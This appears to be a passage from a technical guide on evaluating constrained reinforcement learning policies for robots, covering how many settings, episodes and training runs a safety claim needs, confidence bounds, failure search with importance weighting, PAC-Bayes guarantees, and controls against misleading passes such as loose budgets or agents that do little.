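| Test | Mean return | Mean cost | Settings within 25 | Mean excess | CVaR, worst 20% of settings | Highest cost, and where | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
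| Training layouts | 20.0 | 18 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 22 | 23, layout 7 | 8% |
| New layouts, same kind | 19.5 | 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.3 | 26 | 29, layout 12 | 10% |
| Changed mass and friction | 19.2 | 24 | 16 of 20 | 7 | 60 | 60, heavy robot on slick floor | 24% |
| Sensor noise | 19.6 | 26 | 4 of 20 | 1.2 | 28 | 28, strongest noise | 41% |

The policy's mean cost exceeds the budget only in the sensor noise test. But its costs there are all between 24 and 28, so training with a slightly smaller budget might fix this. The changes in mass and friction are a more serious problem because the policy goes far over budget in four settings, even though its mean cost is within budget. The developer could retrain with those settings included, or tell buyers not to run a heavily loaded robot on a slick floor.

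## How many environments, episodes and training runs a claim needs

In the model results table, the policy exceeded its budget in four of the 20 settings with changed mass and friction. Another 20 settings might have given two failures or seven, and a second policy from the same algorithm might have failed somewhere else. Three sources of variation are at work:

- Episodes within a setting: the same policy on the same floor has a different cost each time, because goals, starting positions and some of its actions are random.
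- Settings: a heavy load or a slick floor changes the expected cost itself.
- Training runs: the same algorithm with a different random seed produces a different policy.

More episodes improve the estimate for the tested settings but give no information about other settings. A company deploying one trained policy needs enough episodes and enough settings. A researcher recommending an algorithm also needs enough training runs.

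### Why 1,000 episodes can be worth only 37

Let S be the standard deviation of the expected cost between settings, and E the standard deviation of episode costs within a setting. If the evaluator runs m episodes in each of M random settings, then

variance of the measured mean = S²/M + E²/(M × m)

Suppose the mean cost per episode is 15 in 80% of settings and 60 in the rest. The standard deviation between settings, S, is then 18. Suppose also that the standard deviation between episodes in the same setting, E, is 30. With 100 episodes in each of ten settings, the variance of the estimated mean cost is S²/10 + E²/1,000 = 32.4 + 0.9 = 33.3, which gives a standard error of 5.8. If each of the 1,000 episodes had its own setting, the standard error would be 1.1. Just 37 episodes, each in a different setting, would estimate the mean about as precisely as 1,000 episodes in ten settings. Adding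 more episodes in the same ten settings cannot bring the standard error below 5.7.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that standard statistical bounds do not apply to episodes pooled across settings, because episodes from one setting are independent of each other only once the setting is fixed.

A confidence interval therefore has to treat settings and training runs as the units. For five policies tested in the same 20 settings, the evaluator can resample as follows:

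1. Make a table of mean costs with five rows for the policies and 20 columns for the settings.
2. Draw five rows at random, allowing repeats, and 20 columns in the same way.
3. Calculate the mean cost, or any other measure, from the cells where these rows and columns cross.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

For a claim about a single policy, only the columns need resampling. Resampling individual episodes instead would make the interval much too narrow, at about ±2 around the mean rather than ±11 in the example with ten settings.

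Resampling works poorly with very few units. With three runs, it underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average. It also fails when no setting is over budget, because every resample then contains no violations.

### What a clean result proves

Let p be the share of all possible settings in which the policy exceeds its budget. If the evaluator draws n settings independently, the probability of finding no violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

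(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Settings, all within budget | 95% upper limit on the violating share |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to the diabetes study, which had nine unseen patients per group. A controller that kept all nine safe could still be unsafe for up to 28% of such patients.

Evaluators can allow for some failures if they test more settings. To keep the upper limit at 5%, they need 93 settings if one fails and 124 if two fail.

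With four violations in 20 settings, the exact 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate were at the lower end, four or more violations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, four or fewer would be equally rare. The normal approximation gives 2% to 38%, which understates how high the rate could be. With 40 violations in 200 settings, the exact interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

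These limits assume that the settings are independent draws from the distribution of settings in which the policy will be used. A grid of masses and friction levels violates this assumption because it includes extreme values as often as ordinary ones. A sample of 59 warehouses by the same builder also violates it if they share a floor plan.

The limits also assume that the evaluator knows without error whether each setting is within budget. If a setting's true cost is 26 and the measurement has a standard error of 3, the setting will appear to be within budget 37% of the time.

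### How many episodes per setting

To account for wrong verdicts, the evaluator can add a safety margin to each measured cost and pass the setting only if the total is within the budget of 25. The margin should be large enough that a setting truly over budget passes with probability at most β. If a proportion p of settings is truly over budget, a random setting fails the test with probability at least p(1 − β). Dividing the upper limit on the test's failure rate by 1 − β therefore gives an upper limit on p. With β = 5%, 59 settings that all pass give a limit of 5.2% instead of 5%.

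The number of episodes depends on how the evaluator calculates the margin. These are the numbers needed for a margin of 5, with β = 5%, a standard deviation of 30 and episode costs between 0 and 1,000:

| Method | Episodes per setting |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of costs | About 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured spread | About 2,550 |
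| Normal approximation | About 100 |

The first two methods are valid for any distribution of costs in that range. The normal approximation can fail if most of the cost comes from a few rare episodes. For example, a type of accident that happens in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

Schnitzer and colleagues combine the two kinds of uncertainty in a theorem. They calculate a confidence limit for each task, count the tasks whose limit misses the requirement, and solve an equation for the share of new tasks in which the policy may fall short. When they checked the results against 10 million simulated episodes per environment, the guarantees held in every case. The equation is conservative, though. For 200 tasks that all pass, with β = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, it gives a limit of about 7%, while the simple division by 1 − β gives 2.3%.

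A claim about single episodes takes much less testing. The evaluator runs one episode in each of 299 random settings. If no episode's cost exceeds 25, the evaluator can be 95% confident that an episode in another random setting has at most a 1% chance of going over budget. As before, one episode per setting can't show whether an over-budget episode came from a hard setting or from bad luck.

### How many training runs

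Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to measure how much results depend on the number of training runs. They trained eight algorithms with 20 random seeds each on all eight Level 1 tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it much less.

Some of this early improvement comes from the formula for the interval. With two runs, the usual formula gives a half-width of 9.0 times the standard deviation between runs. The multiple falls to 2.5 with three runs and 1.2 with five.

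An interval of ±22% is still wide for a budget test. Around a mean cost of 24, it would run from about 19 to 29. The 22% is an average over cost and reward, so it is only a rough guide for cost.

Results from three runs can also look more certain than they are. On two tasks, reaching for a target with a robot arm and pushing a block with a robot, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. The number of runs needed varied widely between tasks. With ten runs, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

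When training sometimes fails outright, it helps to count the runs that stay within budget. If all five runs do, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of runs that would exceed the budget. The limit is 26% for ten runs without a failure and 10% for 29. Tomilin and colleagues measured their policies in the training environment, so the spread between runs on a slick floor might be larger.

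### Searching for bad settings

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, an evaluator would have needed over 300,000 episodes, which is more than the training took.

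Their search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. Earlier versions of an agent fall more often, so the search used their falls to train a neural network to predict which starting postures are dangerous. It then drew many ordinary postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The method depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions.

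Conditions that make an agent exceed its budget may be easier to find than failures recorded only as yes or no, because the measured cost gives the search more guidance. For example, if a slightly heavier load raises the cost from 15 to 22, the next test can use an even heavier load.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent acts as an adversary, choosing a disturbance at each step and learning to cause a failure through the most probable sequence it can find. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a notable early use was to find likely ways for aircraft using a prototype collision avoidance system to collide in mid-air.

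Recent work applies such searches to larger systems. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) shows how slow random simulation, the alternative, is. About 800 million random simulations of a car at an intersection took three weeks and produced around 5,000 failures, or one in 160,000. The paper uses these failures to evaluate diffusion models, which learn to generate failures by gradually turning random noise into realistic examples.

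*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and a diffusion method to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found rare failures where random testing found none. The paper also groups the failures by their patterns of sensor noise, which helps engineers trace them to specific flaws in the truck's perception. *Gimitest* (2026) provides a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies and describes how searching over starting conditions can reveal unsafe behaviour.

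A search can miss whole types of failure if it keeps returning to the first one it finds. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore also measures coverage, how much of the full range of known failures the search reproduces. In a scenario with widely scattered failures, its diffusion model scored 0.80 out of 1.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

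When a search selects episodes because they are dangerous, the proportion that fail mostly reflects how well the search finds dangerous episodes. One fall in 33 such episodes gives a failure rate of 3%, which is over 3,000 times the true rate.

To estimate the true rate, the evaluator has to know how much more often the search picks each setting than it would occur in use. Each failure then counts with a weight of

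probability of the setting in use / probability of the setting in the search

Suppose heavy robots on slick floors make up 1% of real settings but half of the search's 100 tests. Of those 50 tests, 40 go over budget, and none of the other 50 do. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02/100 = 0.8%, compared with an unweighted rate of 40%.

However, a single failure among the other 50 tests would have a weight of 1.98 and raise the estimated rate from 0.8% to 2.8%. If the search never visited ordinary settings, the estimate would miss any failures there. The evaluator cannot calculate weights if the search moves towards the worst case without known sampling probabilities.

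*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) handles this by mixing searched cases with ordinary random ones. If a quarter of the tests come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 4, which allows a firm upper limit on the failure probability. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) derives exact weights for a diffusion-based search and proves that the search finds failures more often than random sampling only if its scoring rule ranks failures above safe cases.

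Uesato and colleagues also used weights. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. They warn that the estimate will often be too low if the network overlooks some dangerous postures.

### Guarantees for unseen environments

All the limits so far require test environments that the developer did not use in training. PAC-Bayes bounds can use the training environments instead, with an allowance for how closely the policy may have fitted them. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) used this approach to bound a robot's expected cost in new environments.

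Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, applied it to a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms. They first trained a whole distribution of policies, P₀, in simulated rooms with random furniture, then fine-tuned it in N more realistic rooms to obtain a new distribution, P. For any score between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average score in new rooms ≥ average score in the N rooms − √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/(2N))

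KL(P‖P₀) measures how far fine-tuning moved the distribution. Even if it is zero, the allowance at 99% confidence is about 0.20 with 100 environments and 0.07 with 1,000, so the method needs at least a few hundred.

With 1,000 realistic rooms, the bound guaranteed that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 70.8% of runs. It avoided them in 79.4% of runs in new simulated rooms and in 86.7% of 30 real trials. The real trials are consistent with the bound but add only modest support, because they covered just ten locations, with three trials in each.

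The guarantee is sound but allows a collision in 29% of runs. It applies to policies drawn at random from P and covers only the average over rooms. A cost budget would be harder to guarantee. If episode costs range from 0 to 1,000, an allowance of 0.07 corresponds to about 66 units of cost, far more than the budget of 25. Hsu and colleagues used a slightly tighter version of the bound, but with a measured cost of 18 in 1,000 rooms, even that would guarantee only a limit of about 41.

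Some later papers guarantee different things. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) bounds performance on new episodes and distinguishes this from safety in the sense of avoiding obstacles. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) bounds a controller's true cost and builds stability into its design. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies average performance, including whether the agent stays within a safety budget, using 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and perturbation.

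The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that basic PAC-Bayes bounds assume bounded losses and independent data, and that reinforcement learning typically violates both assumptions. Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each run between 0 and 1 and treating each room as one independent data point.

The guarantee still depends on the assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as those used to derive it. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption when moving from realistic simulation to real rooms, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave changes in the distribution to future work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) relaxes the assumption for simulators by combining many simulated tests with a few real ones. The real tests must still be drawn independently from the environments where the robot will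 work.

### A budget for one study

Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its hazard robot keeps its average cost within 25 in at least 95% of its customers' warehouses. The evaluator draws 200 combinations of layout, load and friction at random from customer records. Up to four may fail, because the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then 4.5%, or 4.8% after dividing by 0.95 to allow for wrong verdicts, which is below the 5% allowed.

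With 100 episodes per setting, the margin is about 5, and a setting with a true cost of 18 fails about a quarter of the time. With 400 episodes, the margin is 2.5 and such a setting almost always passes, so the study uses 400. These margins rely on the normal approximation, so the evaluator should check that a few extreme episodes do not dominate the costs.

| Part of the study | Size | Claim if it succeeds |
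|---|---|---|
| The policy for sale | 200 random settings, 400 episodes in each | Within budget in at least 95% of such settings |
| The training method | Ten new runs, all tested in the same 200 settings | At least 74% of runs would pass this test |
| Directed search | 20,000 episodes on the policy for sale | None about rates; a list of settings to fix or rule out |

The first part takes 80,000 episodes, or 80 million simulation steps. These take 80 seconds to run at a million steps per second and a little over an hour at 20,000. The training runs need more simulation, since each one in CRAX takes 500 million steps. A company that sells only one policy can skip them, as long as it chose that policy without looking at the 200 test settings.

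## Scores that pass or fail for the wrong reason

A policy can pass in all 200 random settings without having learned anything about safety. The budget may be too loose to matter, or the robot may hardly move or fall over before it can do much harm. A policy can also fail because no policy could have stayed within budget in that setting, or because the cost function changed along with the environment. An evaluator can usually detect these faults by adding one more measurement or policy to the test.

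### Budgets that do not bind

A budget binds if an agent that ignores cost would exceed it. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, a humanoid moves forward and incurs a cost when its centre of mass rises too high. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, has a mean cost of 20.2 at Level 1, within the budget of 25. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot crosses a path with hazard zones, plain PPO's cost is 15.0 at Level 1 and 21.8 at Level 2, and exceeds the budget only at Level 3, where it is 36.7. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the algorithms differ only in reward on the two Level 1 tasks. In their ranking, the algorithm with the highest reward among those within budget wins the task. Plain PPO wins one task at Level 1 and another at Level 2, so the budget is too loose on those tasks.

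The control is to train an unconstrained policy in the same training environment, freeze it, and run it in every test setting. It has to run in every setting because a change in the environment can keep even an unconstrained policy within budget. Suppose cost is the number of steps per episode on which a robot exceeds a speed limit, and an unconstrained policy's cost is 300. With a heavy load, the motors are too weak to reach the limit for long, and that policy's cost drops to 10. A drop in the constrained policy's cost from 24 to 3 would then be weak evidence of robustness to heavy loads, because the load would have kept almost any policy within budget.

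One unconstrained policy may not be enough to show whether a budget can be met without a constraint. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, Tomilin and colleagues trained both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) without a constraint, and PPO met the budget but SAC exceeded it. The unconstrained policy's reward matters too, since its cost may be low only because it can't do the task in the new setting.

How far the unconstrained policy exceeds the budget also shows how much danger a constrained policy must avoid to pass. Ji and colleagues report that plain PPO, controlling the four-legged Doggo robot, incurs a cost of 32.7 when pushing a box and 828.5 on the easier of two Circle tasks. A constrained policy that stays within a budget of 25 has therefore avoided far more danger on the Circle task.

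### Agents that are safe because they do little

Doggo also provides an extreme example of inactivity. On the harder version of the Goal task, plain PPO earned a reward of 42.04 at a cost of 123.3. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on the same task. All eight kept their cost between 0 and 3.33, but none earned a reward above 0.28, less than 1% of PPO's. If an evaluator froze one of these policies and tested it with a heavier body or on a slicker floor, it would probably pass, because a robot that barely moves rarely reaches a hazard.

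Tetteh and Fleming warn that a policy can lower its cost "by ceasing to perform the task", so they report reward alongside cost, but the two averages can still mislead. Suppose a robot stands still in half of its episodes, with no cost and no reward, and drives recklessly in the other half, with a cost of 48 and a reward of 40. Its mean cost is 24 and its mean reward is 20, which a careful and productive robot could also score. Plotting reward against cost for each episode reveals the two kinds of behaviour. When Tetteh and Fleming made such plots, the safe episodes on one navigation task had almost no reward. On another, their method combined safety with a high reward in only 7% of episodes.

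Another control is to require a minimum reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium and considers a method for the best safety score only if its reward is positive. Zero is a low threshold, and all eight Doggo policies would clear it. A stricter minimum would be half the best reward that any tested policy earns within budget.

PPO's reward is a less reliable reference. On CRAX's Point Goal task at Level 2, PPO-Lag earned 16.7, which is 56% of plain PPO's 30.0. But FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the same budget, so PPO-Lag earned only 23% of the reward shown to be achievable. PPO-Lag was the only algorithm to stay within budget on every task at Levels 2 and 3, but it gave up reward on tasks like this one to do so.

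PPO-Lag's cost on this task was 7.3, compared with 24.6 for FOCOPS, so PPO-Lag's cost could rise much more on a slick floor before it exceeded the budget. The evaluator can compare algorithms fairly by choosing policies with similar rewards, as Tetteh and Fleming do when they ask whether an algorithm can reduce the worst costs without losing reward.

A single hyperparameter can determine whether an agent is reckless or inactive. Tomilin and colleagues varied the discount that PPO with the Sauté method applies to its remaining budget. On Point Goal at Level 1, a discount of 0.99 gave a reward of 34.6 and a cost of 93.6, while 0.999 gave a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2. The second policy would look like a success if only cost were reported.

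### Small gaps after a bad start

In the diabetes study, PCPO showed no gap between its training and test results only because it had already failed on the training patient. Kwon and colleagues report both results beside the gap, so readers can see this.

A cost that is already near its maximum has the same effect. On Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit task for the half-cheetah, plain PPO has a cost of 933 per 1,000-step episode. The maximum is 1 per step, so its cost can rise by at most 67, however the evaluator changes the floor. A constrained policy that starts at 20 could rise by 980, so its cost can easily rise more than PPO's even if the policy is still much safer.

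### Episodes that end early or run long

A robot that falls over early can stay within its cost budget while exceeding the allowed rate of 0.025 per step. For example, a cost of 15 in 300 steps is a rate of 0.05 per step.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found this problem while training agents to control a one-legged hopping robot with a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had lower costs per episode than SAC-LB, a version of SAC that penalises the agent more as it nears its limit. But TRPO-Lag's episodes were much shorter, which left fewer steps in which to incur costs. Eckel and colleagues therefore divided the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. Over the worst 10% of cases, TRPO-Lag scored 0.85 and SAC-LB 0.76, so SAC-LB was safer by this measure.

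This measure cannot replace the budget. In one of Eckel and colleagues' navigation tasks, TRPO-Lag had the best scores of five algorithms late in training. Yet it went straight through the forbidden region, and its final policy had a cost of 9.39 per episode against a limit of 5.

An agent can also learn to end episodes early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a simulated pendulum whose episode ends if it tilts too far. When the only aim is to minimise total cost, tipping the pendulum over is a locally optimal strategy because it stops cost from accumulating. A penalty for ending early or a bonus for each step survived reduces the problem. CRAX's Walker Pathway uses both, with an extra cost for falling and a reward for staying upright.

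To score a frozen policy, an evaluator can charge the missing steps at the allowed rate. For a budget d, a full length of T steps and an actual length of L:

adjusted cost = cost + (d/T) × (T − L)

For the robot that fell, the formula gives 15 + 0.025 × 700 = 32.5, which is over budget. The mean adjusted cost exceeds d exactly when the total cost divided by the total number of steps exceeds d/T, so comparing it with d tests the cost rate in the budget's own units. The formula adds no cost for the fall itself, so the evaluator should add one if a fall could injure someone or break the robot.

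The same caution applies to comparisons between tasks. CRAX uses a budget of 25 per episode for both its reaching task, where episodes last 200 steps, and its pushing task, where they last 2,000. The allowed cost per step is therefore 0.125 in the reaching task and 0.0125 in the pushing task.

Longer test episodes have the opposite effect. If a policy accumulates a cost of 20 in 1,000 steps and the evaluator runs it for 2,000, it will accumulate about 40 and exceed a budget of 25, although it drives exactly as before. Doubling the budget to 50 fixes this if the budget represents a rate of harm, but would be wrong if it represents a fixed total, such as the number of knocks a fragile load can survive. The evaluator should also report the cost of each half separately, because errors may build up and make the second half more dangerous.

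### Settings in which no policy could pass

Some starting positions lead to an accident whatever the policy does. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle. The distance a car needs to stop is

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. On ice, it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres. If a test starts the car at this speed on a single-lane road, 40 metres from a wall, any policy can pass by braking on the dry road, but no policy can stop in time on the ice. But if the policy itself accelerated to 20 metres per second on the ice, the crash should count as a failure.

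*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls such starting states infeasible and applies its safety constraint only to the feasible ones. An evaluator can likewise report the two groups separately, following the example of *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021), which identifies the infeasible starting states in a task resembling Safety Gym's Goal task for three distributions of starting positions.

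The check has to extend far enough into the future. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes states where some policy can satisfy the constraint for now from states where this will remain possible forever. A planner that checks only one second ahead would detect no problem for the car on the ice, because the wall would still be about 20 metres away.

Infeasibility is usually milder with a cost budget. The hazard robot can almost always stay within its budget of 25 by standing still, but there may be no policy that stays within it and still earns a reasonable reward. A short calculation is sometimes enough to check this. Suppose a continuous barrier of hazard zones, 40 centimetres wide, divides the floor, and the robot moves 2 centimetres per step. Each crossing takes 20 steps and adds 20 to the cost, so the budget allows only one crossing per episode.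 If goals appear on either side at random, a robot that reaches 20 goals has to cross about ten times, for a total cost of about 200. A policy can therefore fail on this floor even if it has generalized well.

Where calculation is too hard, the evaluator can train a reference policy in the test setting, as with the crowded layouts earlier. If that policy fails too, the cause may be its training and not the setting. For example, the best safe position in each of Eckel and colleagues' navigation tasks is in a narrow corridor, so a good solution exists, but none of the five algorithms learned to reach it safely on the two hardest levels.

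Tetteh and Fleming found something similar when they trained their method on Point Goal with different numbers of hazards. Even with a single hazard, which a robot could drive around, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 40.9, well over 25. They used only one training run per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a reference policy's failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible, so the evaluator should try several algorithms before concluding that it is.

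### Variations that change the cost function

A change to the environment can also change how the simulator calculates cost. In CRAX, one type of round hazard zone has a cost per step proportional to

max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius)

A robot 20 centimetres from the centre of a zone with a 30-centimetre radius incurs one third of the maximum cost. If the evaluator enlarges the radius to 40 centimetres, a robot in the same place incurs half the maximum, so its cost rises by 50% although its behaviour hasn't changed.

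Speed limits can also change. Tomilin and colleagues set each robot's limit relative to the speed an unconstrained agent reaches with the same body, so the Level 1 limits range from 0.74 metres per second for the hopper to 3.21 for the half-cheetah. Suppose an evaluator gives the ant robot longer legs and repeats this procedure, and the limit rises from 2.62 to 3.0. A frozen policy that now runs at 2.9 instead of 2.5 would pass, although it would have broken the original limit.

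Even moving a test between similar suites can change the cost. Ji and colleagues explain that Safety Gym's default cost for a step is 0 or 1, however many violations occur at once. Safety-Gymnasium adds the violations together. A robot that spends 20 steps in hazard zones and touches a vase on eight of them can incur a cost of 20 in Safety Gym and 28 in Safety-Gymnasium.

The evaluator can measure how much of a rise in cost comes from the changed cost function by saving the robot's position, speed and contacts at every step, then scoring the test episodes under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose the hazard robot's cost is 20 in training and 34 in a test with larger zones, but the test episodes would score 21 under the original zone size. Then the robot's behaviour accounts for 1 point of the rise and the new rule for 13.

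Those 13 count as failures to generalize only if the policy's sensors show the edges of the zones, because it could then have kept a greater distance. If the sensors show only the centres, the policy could not detect that the zones had grown. In either case, a buyer whose floors have large zones would need a different policy.

### Reading the controls together

The table shows invented results for one frozen hazard-robot policy on four new floors. In training, the policy earned a reward of 20 at a cost of 22. The last two columns show the controls, a frozen unconstrained policy and a constrained policy trained on the new floor.

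| Floor | Reward | Cost | Mean length | Cost, unconstrained policy | Reward and cost, policy trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slick | 19 | 24 | 1,000 | 90 | 20 and 22 |
| Deep carpet | 5 | 6 | 1,000 | 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Ramps | 6 | 15 | 300 | 40 | 15 and 21 |
| Barrier without a gap | 18 | 190 | 1,000 | 210 | 2 and 24 |

Judged by cost alone, the policy passes on three of the four floors. The pass on the slick floor is good evidence that the policy generalizes, because the budget binds there and the policy still does its job. The pass on carpet is weak evidence, because even the unconstrained policy stays within budget there. On the ramps, the policy passes only because the robot falls early. Until then it incurs cost at twice the allowed rate, and the policy trained on the ramps shows that better performance was possible. The failure at the barrier is also weak evidence about generalization,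 because the barrier may make useful work impossible within the budget.

The carpet result still matters to a buyer with carpeted floors, because the robot's cost is low there. It can support a claim about where the robot is safe to use, but not a claim that the policy learned to avoid hazards in general. Evaluators should write down the rules for setting results aside before they run the test, so that a developer can't call every failed setting infeasible and keep every pass.
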